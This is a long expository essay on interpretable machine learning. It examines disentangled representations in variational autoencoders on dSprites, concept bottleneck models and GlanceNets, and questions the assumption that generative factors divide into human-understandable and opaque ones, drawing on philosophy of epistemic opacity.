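# Human-Understandable and Opaque Latent Factors in Learned Representations

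## Generative factors, learned representations and two observers

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how people can understand what a trained model computes and why it produces its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into long lists of internal numbers and then into a prediction. Ordinary training rewards only the accuracy of the prediction, so the internal numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Much research therefore tries to build or find internal variables that match properties people have words for, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the width of the gap between the bones of a knee. Some theories in this area assume that the factors behind the data divide into those that people understand and those that they do not. The vocabulary of these theories is easiest to learn from an example small enough to list every factor.

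### The dSprites images

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a set of 64 × 64 pixel pictures, each showing a single white figure on a black background. A program drew the pictures by varying five settings: the figure's shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values, the smallest half the largest), rotation (40 angles), horizontal position (32 values) and vertical position (32 values). Each combination appears exactly once, so the set contains 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 pictures. Colour is formally a sixth setting, but its only value is white.

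Settings like these are generative factors, variables in the world that help determine what an observer receives. Together they are usually written G, with G₁ for shape, G₂ for size and so on. The picture is the observation X, here a grid of 4,096 pixel values. An encoder is the part of a model that computes the representation, a list of numbers M = (M₁, …, Mₖ), from X. The encoder does not take G as an input, so any information in M about the figure's size or angle comes from the pixels.

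Nobody has a complete list of the generative factors behind ordinary photographs. With dSprites, researchers know the factors exactly and can check a representation against them. Matthey and colleagues built the dataset as a "unit test" (a programmer's term for a small check of a single function) of disentanglement. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) informally call a representation disentangled when each of its variables is sensitive to one generative factor and relatively insensitive to the rest. For example, one variable changes when the figure grows, and another when it slides to the left. In an entangled representation, either change shifts many variables at once.

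### Interventions and common causes

Checking for disentanglement requires an intervention, which forces a factor to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. In the standard notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, setting size to 0.5 is written do(size ← 0.5). *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) compares the procedure to giving a person a knob for each factor and a display of M. The person turns only the size knob and watches which numbers change.

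Turning a knob is different from sorting through existing data. Suppose a collector takes a few thousand pictures from dSprites and keeps mostly large squares and small hearts. Size and shape are correlated in this collection, and anyone who picks out the large figures will get mostly squares. But turning up the size knob on a picture of a heart gives a large heart. The shape stays the same because the correlation came from the collector's choice, which influenced both factors. Such a common cause is written C in the literature. The full dSprites set has no such correlation, since every combination occurs once, but real data sets usually do, because people photograph some things in some places and not in others.

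Marconato and colleagues make this the definition of disentanglement for the factors themselves, as opposed to the representation. A set of factors is disentangled if, for a given C, forcing some of them to new values leaves the probabilities of each remaining factor as they were:

p(Gᵢ | C, do(the other factors ← new values)) = p(Gᵢ | C)

Factors can therefore be both correlated and disentangled. The condition is still restrictive. A child's age and height would fail it, because a change in age also changes height, so no one could control the two separately. dSprites meets the condition by construction.

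### Variational autoencoders

A model can learn variables that track the size and position of the figures without anyone labelling them. The usual tool for learning without labels in this literature is the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. For each picture, a network called the encoder produces a mean and a spread for every variable in the representation, instead of one exact value. The model draws a value at random from each of these distributions, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from the drawn values. Training aims to make the rebuilt picture resemble the original and to keep each distribution close to a fixed, simple one (the prior), normally a bell curve centred on zero. The second aim penalizes variables for carrying information about the picture. A variable whose distribution matches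 the prior for every picture incurs no penalty, but it also carries no information.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, gave the price an adjustable weight β. In their notation z stands for the representation, and training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q is the encoder, p(x | z) is the decoder and p(z) is the prior. The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the picture, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's ranges differ from the prior. Setting β to 1 gives Kingma and Welling's original model.

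Higgins and colleagues trained such a model on the 737,280 shapes, with ten variables and β set to 4. Five of the ten carried information. One tracked horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, while the other two together tracked rotation. With β set to 0, the same architecture produced an entangled representation. Higgins and colleagues write that agreement between the learned variables and human intuition is "not guaranteed", although they found it very common. The better disentangled models also often rebuilt blurrier pictures.

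Burgess and colleagues give an even simpler demonstration, using pictures of one blurred spot that differ only in the spot's position. A standard variational autoencoder spread the two coordinates over four variables, and at some points a tiny change in one variable made the spot jump. With β set to 150, the model used two variables, and a small change in either moved the spot slightly.

The two rotation variables in the 2016 experiment behaved roughly like the cosine and sine of an angle. They repeated according to each figure's symmetry, once in a full turn for the heart, twice for the ellipse and four times for the square. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports the matching pattern for the best models from two training methods, with two peaks for the ellipse and four for the square. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the encoder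 cannot tell the two angles apart from the pixels. Even in this simple setting, a learned variable may follow a factor closely without matching it exactly. The drawing program has one rotation setting, while the learned code has two variables whose meaning depends on the shape.

### Why highlighting pixels is not enough

Many explanation methods highlight parts of the input rather than describe the model's internal variables. A saliency map, the best-known kind, colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would change the output. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a picture of a red sports car that a classifier has tagged as "positive". The map highlights the car but does not show whether the tag depends on the presence of a car, its red colour or its sportiness. These readings lead to different expectations about a red bus or a grey family car. Similarly, in dSprites,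 the pixels that make a figure a heart also make it large and place it in the upper left, so highlighting them cannot separate the factors.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested saliency maps on people. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were correct in some training sets and often random in others. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to judge whether its predictions depended more on the object or on the caption. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from these networks and rated how important the object and the caption had been. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The study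 covered only two kinds of saliency map, but it was in one respect an easy case for highlighting, because the caption and the object lie in different parts of the picture, unlike "red" and "sporty".

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people would rather ask whether the "glass" concept or the "paper" concept mattered, and which mattered more. The two main ways to answer this are to build the concepts into the model or to look for them afterwards.

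### Concepts inside the model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues took the first route in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In a concept bottleneck model, one network takes the input and predicts concepts that people have labelled in the training data. A second, usually much simpler, network predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, the model estimates ten clinical properties, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and then computes the severity of arthritis from them. For photographs of birds, it estimates 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and uses them to pick one of 200 species.

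The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the typical error in the severity grade was 0.418 for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for an ordinary network. It did reduce accuracy somewhat on the birds. The bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of pictures, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and about 24% when its two steps were trained separately. The bird labels were also more uniform than the photographs, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that the majority of that species had.

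When the second step is a weighted sum, the explanation comes with the prediction. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, write the score of a class as w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where each z is the activation of a concept on this input and each w is the weight of that concept for the class. The explanation is the list of pairs (w, z). For example, a classifier might accept or reject dSprites figures by size and squareness, with weights of 3 and 0.5 for "accept". A picture with activations of 0.9 and 1.0 gets 2.7 points from size and 0.5 from squareness, so a reader can see that size contributed most of the score, which a saliency map could not have shown. This explanation assumes that the variable named "size" does track size.

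The same design lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that what the model registered as a bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray, she can overwrite that value, and the model updates the severity grade. Koh and colleagues stress that this intervenes on the model, not the patient. For example, swelling might go along with arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then improve the prediction, but producing swelling in a patient's knee would not give the patient arthritis. Turning a knob on G and overwriting an entry of M are therefore separate operations. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on test data for concept bottleneck models, lists both correcting the predicted concept and editing the input so that the concept appears or disappears as options for the user.

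More recent variants keep this feature. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption, and adding one concept to it raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 most often misclassified classes. The added concept always came from the correct class, so the gain is evidence that the classifier responds to edits, but it provides little evidence about whether the original captions were accurate.

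### Concepts found afterwards

A post-hoc concept explainer analyses a trained network without changing it. Suppose a user of TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. Each picture's activations at a chosen layer form a point in a high-dimensional space. A linear classifier finds the boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones, and the direction perpendicular to this boundary represents "more striped". The method then checks, for each zebra picture, whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. The result is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

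Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half. In the caption experiment, their scores closely matched what the networks had relied on. As few as 30 pictures of a concept were sometimes enough. The user can also choose a concept that nobody considered when the network was trained.

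This route fails if the network does not hold the concept in a form the explainer can extract. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers of this general type to look for their bird attributes in an ordinary network and got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Marconato and colleagues add that the extracted concepts need not contain the same information as the network's activations, so a readable explanation can still be unfaithful to the computation.

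### Two observers

Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from one space to another. The model's state lies in the first, whose axes are pixel values and activations, and people work in the second, whose axes are an unknown set of concepts.

We have no reason to expect a model's representation of a picture to be organised like a person's description of it. Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true dSprites factors, limited how much information about them it could pass on, and had it rebuild the picture from that information. They then raised the limit step by step. At 3.1 nats (one nat is about 1.4 bits), the rebuilt pictures showed only where the figure was. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. This order follows from the training objective, which scores pictures pixel by pixel. A figure a few pixels out of place produces a large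 error, while a heart rebuilt as a blob in the right spot produces a smaller one. A person describing the same picture would probably mention the heart first.

Marconato and colleagues base their account of interpretability on a diagram of this situation. Generative factors G, correlated through their common causes, produce an observation X, which two observers encode. The machine encodes X as M, and the person encodes it as H, a vocabulary of properties that the person can recognise and name. These properties need not match the factors G. Given a picture from dSprites, the person might report a small, tilted heart near the top left. The model that Higgins and colleagues trained would encode the same picture in five informative numbers, two of them for the tilt and none of them named.

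## The assumption that some factors are understandable and others opaque

Most people can name everything that varies in dSprites pictures after looking at a few. This is harder with photographs, because a picture of a face, for example, depends on hair colour, age and the angle of the head, but also on many small details of skin and bone that few people have words for. Some researchers therefore divide the generative factors into understandable factors, which a given observer can recognise and name, and opaque factors, which the observer cannot match to any of their concepts. The papers usually call understandable factors "interpretable". Below, "the split" refers to this assumed division of all factors.

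### From a class label to an "interpretable" subset

The formal set-up is older than the claim that some factors are understandable and others opaque. In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) wanted to classify pictures when only a few are labelled. They worked mainly with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and kept the labels of between 100 and 3,000 of its 50,000 training pictures. One of their models treats each picture x as produced jointly by a class y and a list of free numbers z. These numbers are latent variables: the data don't include their values, so the model has to infer them.

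p(y) = Cat(π),  p(z) = N(0, I),  p(x | y, z) = f(x; y, z, θ)

The model draws one of the ten digits with probabilities π (first formula) and gives each free number the bell-curve prior of a variational autoencoder (second formula). A neural network with weights θ then turns the digit and the free numbers into a picture. If a picture has a label, the label fixes y; otherwise, the model estimates each digit's probability. With 100 labels, this model misread about 12% of the test digits, compared with 23% for a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier.

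Kingma and colleagues describe y as content and z as style. They make no claim about what people understand, but in their own pictures the free variable, z, captured something understandable. When they gave z only two numbers, held the digit fixed and moved z across its range, the handwriting changed from upright to slanted, a difference that is easy to recognise and name.

Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2016) brought in interpretability with *Inducing Interpretable Representations with Variational Autoencoders*. Their models have structured variables, whose meaning the modeller specifies, and unstructured ones, which capture the remaining variation. They justify this split on practical grounds, since a user may need to interpret the data only along certain axes, and real images and language vary in too many ways for anyone to model them all. They add that this structure alone may not give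 the variables their intended roles. In a model of handwritten digits, for example, there is no guarantee without some labels that the variable meant for the digit will encode it and leave the style to the other variable.

A year later, Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2017) made the same split in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models*. Their model has interpretable variables y, which are labelled for part of the data, and remaining variables z, which it learns without any labels. They justify the split in one sentence, saying that some variation is easy to explain, at least conceptually, and therefore easy to annotate, whereas other variation is less clear. It is plausible that factors people understand are easier to label, but it does not follow that unlabelled factors are poorly understood. A factor may lack labels because nobody understands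 it, but it may equally lack them because nobody paid for them or because the task did not require them.

Esser, Rombach and Ommer, in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, applied a similar division to networks that had already been trained. Their method reversibly translates a network's activations into groups of numbers. Each group represents one concept that the user understands, except for a "residual concept" that holds everything the named concepts miss. In a test on coloured digits, the 64 numbers of an autoencoder became 12 for the digit, 19 for the colour and 33 for the residual. Esser and colleagues include the residual because nobody can supply example pictures for every concept that matters. Their formula also gives it the highest possible score from the outset, so it always receives at least as many numbers as any named concept.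 The 33 therefore does not measure the share of the network that is beyond understanding.

An argument that some factors must stay unnamed comes from Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen (2021), in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*. They ask whether natural language could describe a face so precisely that the description fits one image only. Their answer is that it clearly could not, since attributes such as age, gender and hair colour are far from defining a face uniquely. They therefore write each image as

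x = Gen(f¹, …, fᵏ, r)

where f¹ to fᵏ are the attributes of interest, which have labels for a few training pictures, r is a single code for all the residual attributes, and Gen is the unknown function that produces the picture. By their own account the residual is a mixture. For faces it may include head pose and lighting, which people understand perfectly well, along with details of facial identity that Gabbay and colleagues call "non-interpretable". They do not try to separate the two, and the numbers inside r may stay entangled.

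This argument shows that any short list of named attributes is incomplete, but it is weaker evidence that some factors are opaque. Such a list might fail to fully describe a face because the face has properties that nobody can recognise, or because a full description takes thousands of ordinary measurements, each understandable.

### How GlanceNets divide the factors and the variables

Marconato and colleagues made the split, previously a modelling convenience, an assumption about the user. Their GlanceNets build on the variational autoencoder and are concept-based models, meaning that they predict through variables intended to be human concepts. They consider a representation interpretable only if the model and the user can communicate with it, which requires its variables to have the same or nearly the same meaning for both. Because the user's own representation is usually unobservable,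 they make a "second, critical assumption" that some of the generative factors, a subset written G_I, are interpretable to the user and can serve as a proxy for the concepts in the user's head.

The paper justifies this assumption in three sentences. It cites Gabbay and colleagues for the claim that not all factors are interpretable, but maintains that in many applications some are. Its examples are the position, shape and colour of a dSprites figure and the hair colour and nose size of a celebrity in CelebA, a collection of photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The paper states that human observers "have a good grasp of such concepts", but reports no test with people. The examples are hard to dispute, and they make it reasonable to believe that understandable factors exist. However, neither the examples nor the citation helps anyone decide where to draw the line between understandable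 and opaque factors.

The model's latent variables mirror this division of the factors. A GlanceNet's encoder produces a set of named variables z_J, which training ties to the understandable factors, and a further set of opaque variables. The decoder uses both sets to rebuild the picture. The classifier computes a weighted sum over z_J alone. Training maximises the objective of a variational autoencoder with one added term, for the predicted class:

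E[log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_J)] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y) )

Training also penalises differences between the named variables and human annotations. Here z is both sets of variables together, y is the class, and the prior now differs from class to class. The opaque variables enter the first term but not the second, because the annotations cover only the understandable factors.

Opaque variables hardly appear in the experiments. To compare GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models, Marconato and colleagues gave each model exactly as many latent variables as the annotated factors needed: 7 for dSprites (shape takes three, one for each figure), 21 for a set of rendered objects on a robot arm, and 10 for CelebA. This left none for opaque factors, even in CelebA, where they acknowledge that the attributes do not fully determine the picture. They also kept only the 10 of CelebA's 40 attributes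 that concept bottleneck models fitted best, which selected for what a model could learn rather than what a person can understand. Nose size, one of their examples of a factor people grasp, is not among the 10. Only a test on MNIST had spare variables. Two of its 10 latent variables stood for the digits 4 and 5, and the other eight were used only for reconstruction.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues adopted the assumption only "temporarily", to simplify the exposition, and then loosened it by extending their definition to the observer's own vocabulary H.

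### The argument in five premises

Together these papers suggest an argument that leads from the split between understandable and opaque factors to communication. None of them presents it in this form, but all its steps appear in the work of Marconato and colleagues.

1. The generative factors determine the observation.
2. The observer understands a definite subset of these factors.
3. A model can learn variables that match the factors in that subset.
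4. Training can keep the opaque factors out of the matched variables.
5. Whatever stays opaque either does not affect the prediction or affects it by an amount that someone can measure.

Conclusion: the machine and the person can communicate through the matched variables.

Marconato and colleagues stipulate the first two premises. The premise that the factors determine the observation is true of dSprites by construction and close to a definition for photographs. If two photographs differ although every listed factor agrees, the list needs another entry. The premise is therefore safe, but the list must then include details such as stray hairs and camera noise, most of which will have to go into the opaque group. Marconato and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the factors themselves are disentangled, and they name applying it to the understandable factors as a limitation of their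 method.

The argument depends more on the claim that the observer understands a definite subset, yet this claim has less support, since the only evidence for it is the examples from dSprites and CelebA. The subset must contain at least one factor, but the argument does not require opaque factors to exist. If an observer understood everything, nothing opaque could leak into the named variables or affect the prediction, so the last two premises would hold trivially. The subset must be definite because training requires a list of factors to annotate, and a leakage test requires a list of factors to keep out. A factor that someone half recognises does not clearly belong on either list.

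Marconato and colleagues use definitions, training methods and measurements to defend the two claims about learning, that variables can match the understandable factors and that the opaque factors can be kept out of those variables. Matching requires each named variable to follow a single factor and to rise or fall steadily with it. They accept an earlier proof that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee even disentanglement, so they rely on annotations of the understandable factors. In practice, a factor counts as understandable in a GlanceNet only if somebody has labelled it.

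Keeping the opaque factors out of the named variables is a stricter requirement. Under the 2023 definition, a named variable must stay the same as long as its own factor does, even when someone forces any other factor to change, whether understandable or opaque. Labels don't guarantee this, because information about other factors can still get into the named variables, a problem researchers call concept leakage. GlanceNets address this by detecting and rejecting pictures unlike those in the training data.

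Gabbay and colleagues tested separation in the opposite direction, by checking whether the residual code still contained the attributes of interest. With 1,000 labels per attribute, a linear classifier that read only the residual code correctly identified the horizontal position of a dSprites figure 4% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing among 32 values. The same test on an earlier method gave 24%. This is a good result for image editing, where the user wants to change one attribute without changing the others. It does not establish what the argument requires, because the position variable could still contain information about texture even if the residual code contained none about position. Marconato and colleagues make this asymmetry explicit in their formal definition of content and style, which allows the style variables to contain information about content but does not allow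 the content variables to contain information about style.

The last premise holds in GlanceNets partly by construction. The classifier uses only the named variables, so once their values are fixed, the opaque ones cannot change the class scores. The correct answer may still depend on an opaque factor, in which case the model loses accuracy. Some designs therefore add a sidechannel, a set of unnamed variables that carries extra information to the prediction. In a GlanceNet, the opaque variables can still affect whether the model gives an answer at all. The model rejects a picture if the picture's encoding lies too far from the typical example of every class, or if the decoder, which uses the opaque variables, rebuilds the picture badly. A user who sees only the named variables and their weights would not know about this effect.

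### Four divisions that resemble the split

The split between understandable and opaque factors is easy to confuse with four other divisions. A data set may have labels for a factor or lack them. Marconato and colleagues call a factor content if it is relevant to the task and style if it is not. A designer may connect a latent variable to the prediction or use it only for reconstruction. Training may leave the learned variables disentangled or entangled. Siddharth and colleagues conflate this last division with the split in a footnote to their 2016 paper, which ties the difference between disentangled and entangled representations to human interpretability.

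The following table applies all five divisions to four factors, the last of which is invented. Suppose a program covers every dSprites figure with a random grain, and the seed, the number that starts the random generator, determines the pattern. Viewers would notice that the surface is rough, but they could not tell one seed from another.

| Factor | Understandable to an ordinary viewer? | Annotated? | Content or style? | For prediction or only for reconstruction? | Disentangled or entangled? |
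|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprite position | Yes | Yes in dSprites, though an experimenter may withhold the labels | Content for finding the figure, style for telling hearts from squares | Prediction in the GlanceNets comparison on dSprites | Either, depending on the training method |
| Hair colour | Yes | Yes in CelebA | Content for describing a person, style for detecting a smile | Prediction in GlanceNets | GlanceNets aim for separate variables; without labels nothing guarantees them |
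| Lighting | Yes | In some sets of face pictures | Style for recognising a person, content for finding the lamp | Either, depending on the model | Its own variable in some models, part of a mixed code in others |
| Random texture seed | No | Yes, if the program records it | Style for naming the shape, content for finding two pictures with the same grain | Usually reconstruction, but a classifier could exploit it if seeds and classes correlate | Either; one variable could in principle store the seed |

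Lighting is the factor classified least consistently. In their experiment on photographs of 38 people, Siddharth and colleagues labelled two factors, the person's identity and the direction of the light. Gabbay and colleagues give lighting and details of identity as examples of what the residual code holds for faces. But in their tests on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, lighting is an attribute of interest and the toy's category belongs to the residual. A toy's category is no harder to name than its lighting, so these choices reflect the purpose of each experiment.

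The seed is the reverse case, because a data set can label it perfectly and a model can encode it in a single variable that encodes nothing else, but a viewer would have no concept to attach to that variable. Labels and disentanglement are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a factor to be understandable.

### Position as a stand-in for an opaque factor

Experiments on the split between understandable and opaque factors need a factor to treat as opaque, and researchers usually choose one whose labels they withhold. In the dSprites leakage test for GlanceNets, Marconato and colleagues trained models on figures that varied in shape, size and rotation, with full labels for all three, while position stayed almost fixed at the centre. They then moved the figures towards two opposite corners. A simple classifier could largely tell the two corners apart using only the variables for shape,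 size and rotation, unless the model rejected the new pictures.

The excluded factor in this test is position, which the same paper lists among the factors human observers understand. The 2023 paper describes the test again and puts position in the group it earlier defined as factors the observer cannot understand. A caption in that paper labels the group "uninterpretable/unobserved", and a footnote says it may also contain interpretable factors. Gabbay and colleagues divide dSprites the other way, treating position and size as the attributes of interest and shape and rotation as the residual. In the MNIST leakage test, the excluded factors are the eight digits other than 4 and 5, which anyone who can read numerals recognises. All of these cases use unannotated factors as substitutes for opaque ones.

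Experimenters have a good reason to substitute understandable factors for opaque ones. To measure whether a factor has leaked, they must know its value in the test pictures, and nobody knows the values of whatever remains of a face after 40 attributes are accounted for. For part of the question, the substitution is also harmless, because an encoder's computation is the same whether or not people have a word for what varies. If position gets into variables trained to hold only shape, size and rotation, then labels for those three did not keep everything else out. One such case refutes the general claim that labels are enough, whether the leaked factor is understandable or opaque.

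A favourable result would support much less. Position consists of two smooth quantities with a large effect on the pixels, and in the experiment by Burgess and colleagues it was the first thing a model with little capacity encoded. A change of texture seed scatters small differences over the whole figure, so a method that keeps position out of the named variables might still fail to keep texture out. Position also hardly varied during training, whereas the nameless details of real faces change from one photograph to the next. The dSprites test therefore concerns variation that is new to the model, and it provides little evidence about familiar variation that the model ought to have stored in its opaque variables. The models tested had no opaque variables, since all five of their latent variables had names.

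A test of this design cannot support the claim that people understand some factors and not others, because no people take part in it. The measured leakage would be the same even if an observer could not see where the figure was. A closer test would add grain, generated from recorded random seeds, to the dSprites figures. The experimenter would first confirm that viewers cannot tell grain from different seeds apart, then measure how much information about the grain reaches the variables named after shape, size and rotation.

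## Understandable to whom

A textile inspector could notice differences between grain patterns that a child would miss. The premise that an observer understands a definite subset of the generative factors therefore cannot be tested until someone specifies the observer. Marconato and colleagues did so in 2023, and in the process gave up the idea that a person's concepts must be a subset of the factors.

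### A vocabulary of the observer's own

In the two-observer model, the person's vocabulary H includes only what matters to that person, and it depends on their background, their expertise and the task. The machine's representation M is related to the factors through the observations they produce, and the same averaging works for the person:

p(M | G) = E[p(M | x)],  p(H | G) = E[p(H | x)],  with x drawn from p(X | G)

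The second formula does not require entries of H to copy entries of G. Marconato and colleagues let H and G differ arbitrarily, and they call the concepts in H "understandable, by definition, to the human they belong to".

Colour blindness is their simplest case. The wavelength of light helps determine an image, so it is a generative factor, but some observers cannot distinguish certain wavelengths. Suppose dSprites had equal numbers of red and green figures, all equally bright. Most people's descriptions of a figure would leave no uncertainty about its colour. An observer who confuses red and green would describe both in the same words, leaving one bit of uncertainty, as much as before the observer looked.

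Marconato and colleagues use the example of a ripe apple to separate understanding a concept from understanding a cause. Biological processes in the tree make the apple look ripe, but most people know very little about them, and shoppers judge ripeness by redness instead. They write that redness is not causally related to the apple's appearance. This is an odd claim, since the pigment in the skin affects how the apple looks, but their argument needs only the weaker claim that "redness", as a shopper uses the word, summarises the apple's appearance and is not one of the processes that produced it. A person can therefore understand a concept that is not one of the generative factors while knowing nothing about those factors.

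A concept-based model that learned from pathologists' labels could be interpretable to a doctor but not to a patient, even if both are looking at the same picture of the same tissue. One label might be "intraepithelial", which means located within the layer of cells that covers or lines an organ. A doctor may need the word to explain a diagnosis, but the patient would not understand it. Marconato and colleagues add that most labels come from existing collections, which may lack the concepts a particular expert uses or give a familiar name a meaning that the user does not share.

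### Concepts that combine several factors

Perceived colour shows why H need not match any subset of G. At each wavelength, the light a surface sends to the eye is the light falling on it times the share it reflects. In a simplified world with only long-wave (reddish) and short-wave (bluish) light, white paper reflects 80% of both. Under a reddish lamp supplying 100 units of long-wave and 25 of short-wave light, it sends 80 and 20 units to the eye. Red paper reflects 80% of long-wave and 20% of short-wave light, so under a white lamp supplying 100 units of each, it also sends 80 and 20.

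A viewer who sees only a small patch of either paper would call it red. When the viewer can see the whole room, their visual system partly compensates for the lamp, and the white paper looks closer to white. Perceived colour therefore depends on the surface, the lamp and the surroundings.

Suppose someone lists the factors that this viewer understands. A list containing only the surface does not explain why the viewer's reports change when the lamp changes. Adding the lamp and the surroundings makes the reports predictable, but it also wrongly implies that the viewer can recover each factor from the patch, when they recognise the factors only in combination.

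This also affects what counts as a good representation. A learned variable that followed perceived redness exactly would be entangled, because it would respond to both surface and lamp. A model with one variable for surface and another for lamp would pass the test for disentanglement, but neither variable would match what the viewer means by colour. Marconato and colleagues allow some mixing, such as storing an object's position in polar coordinates, if the user can follow the transformation and reverse it. Nobody can recover the lamp and surface from perceived colour, since different pairs give the same red. Their definition of a good match still applies, because it also covers H.

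### Finding out what the vocabulary contains

Defining H as understandable does not specify which concepts a given person has. No experiment could refute the definition, because a property that someone does not understand is by definition not in that person's H. But a claim about what a particular person's H contains can be false, for example, that a patient's vocabulary includes "joint space narrowing". Researchers cannot observe H directly, only what people say and do.

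What people say is an imperfect guide to the concepts they hold. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) recall the well-known finding that young children who watch the same amount of liquid go into a tall, thin glass and a short, wide one conclude that the tall glass contains more. Child and adult both use the word "more", but the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. Likewise, an Aristotelian physicist and a Newtonian one could both talk about "motion" and mean different things. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point with an imaginary linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and the speaker's behaviour fits all three.

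The practical problem is smaller than Quine's, because a machine and its user need to share only the concepts in their messages. If a model explains why an apple counts as ripe, its concept of colour must match the user's for red but not necessarily for blue. Marconato and colleagues also expect small differences in meaning to do little harm, as in ordinary conversation. Even a perfect match would not guarantee understanding, since a user may be inattentive or have too much to read.

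The definition thus replaces the original question with one that researchers can answer. They can ask whether a particular radiologist recognises ten named properties, whereas nobody can say which factors of a photograph are understandable in general. The drawback is that the opaque group is no longer a list of factors, as it was, at least in principle, under the original assumption. Once H replaces the subset, the opaque group is whatever information about the observation the person's concepts leave out. This may include part of a factor, such as the difference between two shades that share a name.

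### Not understood now, or never

In philosophy of science, the idea that opacity depends on the observer goes back to work on computer simulations, which perform too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque relative to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the agent's nature makes knowing all of them impossible. Which elements are relevant can also vary between agents, since one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count.

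San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, points out that ordinary opacity depends on what the agent currently knows, so study can remove it, while essential opacity depends on the agent's capacities, which he takes to be fixed. He argues that both come in degrees. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, also asks whether the decision-maker or responsible agent can survey the steps in time. By that standard, a process that a doctor could trace in a month is still opaque if the patient needs an answer today.

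These definitions concern processes, so applying them to factors takes some care. A person who cannot follow the millions of multiplications in an encoder may still recognise that one of its outputs tracks size. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, come closer to discussing factors. In a passage quoted by Ratti (2026) in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, they describe representations with features that match no familiar linguistic concept and ask whether some are "permanently unknowable", without claiming to have found one. The lack of a word for a feature is good evidence that people do not understand it now, but weak evidence that they never could, since every technical term was once new.

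The patient who does not know "intraepithelial" could learn it from a short explanation. A colour-blind observer cannot learn to tell the two wavelengths apart by eye, but they can use an instrument to identify which one is present and reason about the result as well as anyone. People can therefore know about a factor even if they will never be able to recognise it by sight. To establish that a factor is essentially opaque to people, a researcher would have to show that instruments, training and new vocabulary could not make it understandable.

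Philosophers also disagree about whether human limits explain opacity. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to developers who neglect good software engineering, a fault they could correct. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), Ramón Alvarado (not the Rafael Alvarado who wrote with Humphreys) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from agents' limitations. If he is right, an account of opacity that mentions only the observer is incomplete.

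Ratti himself argues, against Humphreys, that opacity matters for some goals and not others. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot use a large machine-learning model to explain a tumour's mechanism, because they cannot match the model's parts to biological entities and processes. They can still use it to sort tumours into types and check the result against clinical and laboratory measurements. The same opaque factor may therefore be a serious obstacle for one user of a model and irrelevant to another.

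### The case for shared concepts

Differences between observers would matter much less if all capable learners arrived at the same concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. For most physical systems, according to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on a distant thermometer depends on little more than its temperature. The hypothesis is that people's concepts are summaries like temperature, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones.

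Its best support comes from language. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. If babies had to consider every logically possible meaning, as in Quine's story, a few examples could never single one out. They must therefore have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word, and in much the same way as the adults around them. The paper also cites neural networks, which seem to contain many recognisable concepts, and the successful merging of parts from different networks.

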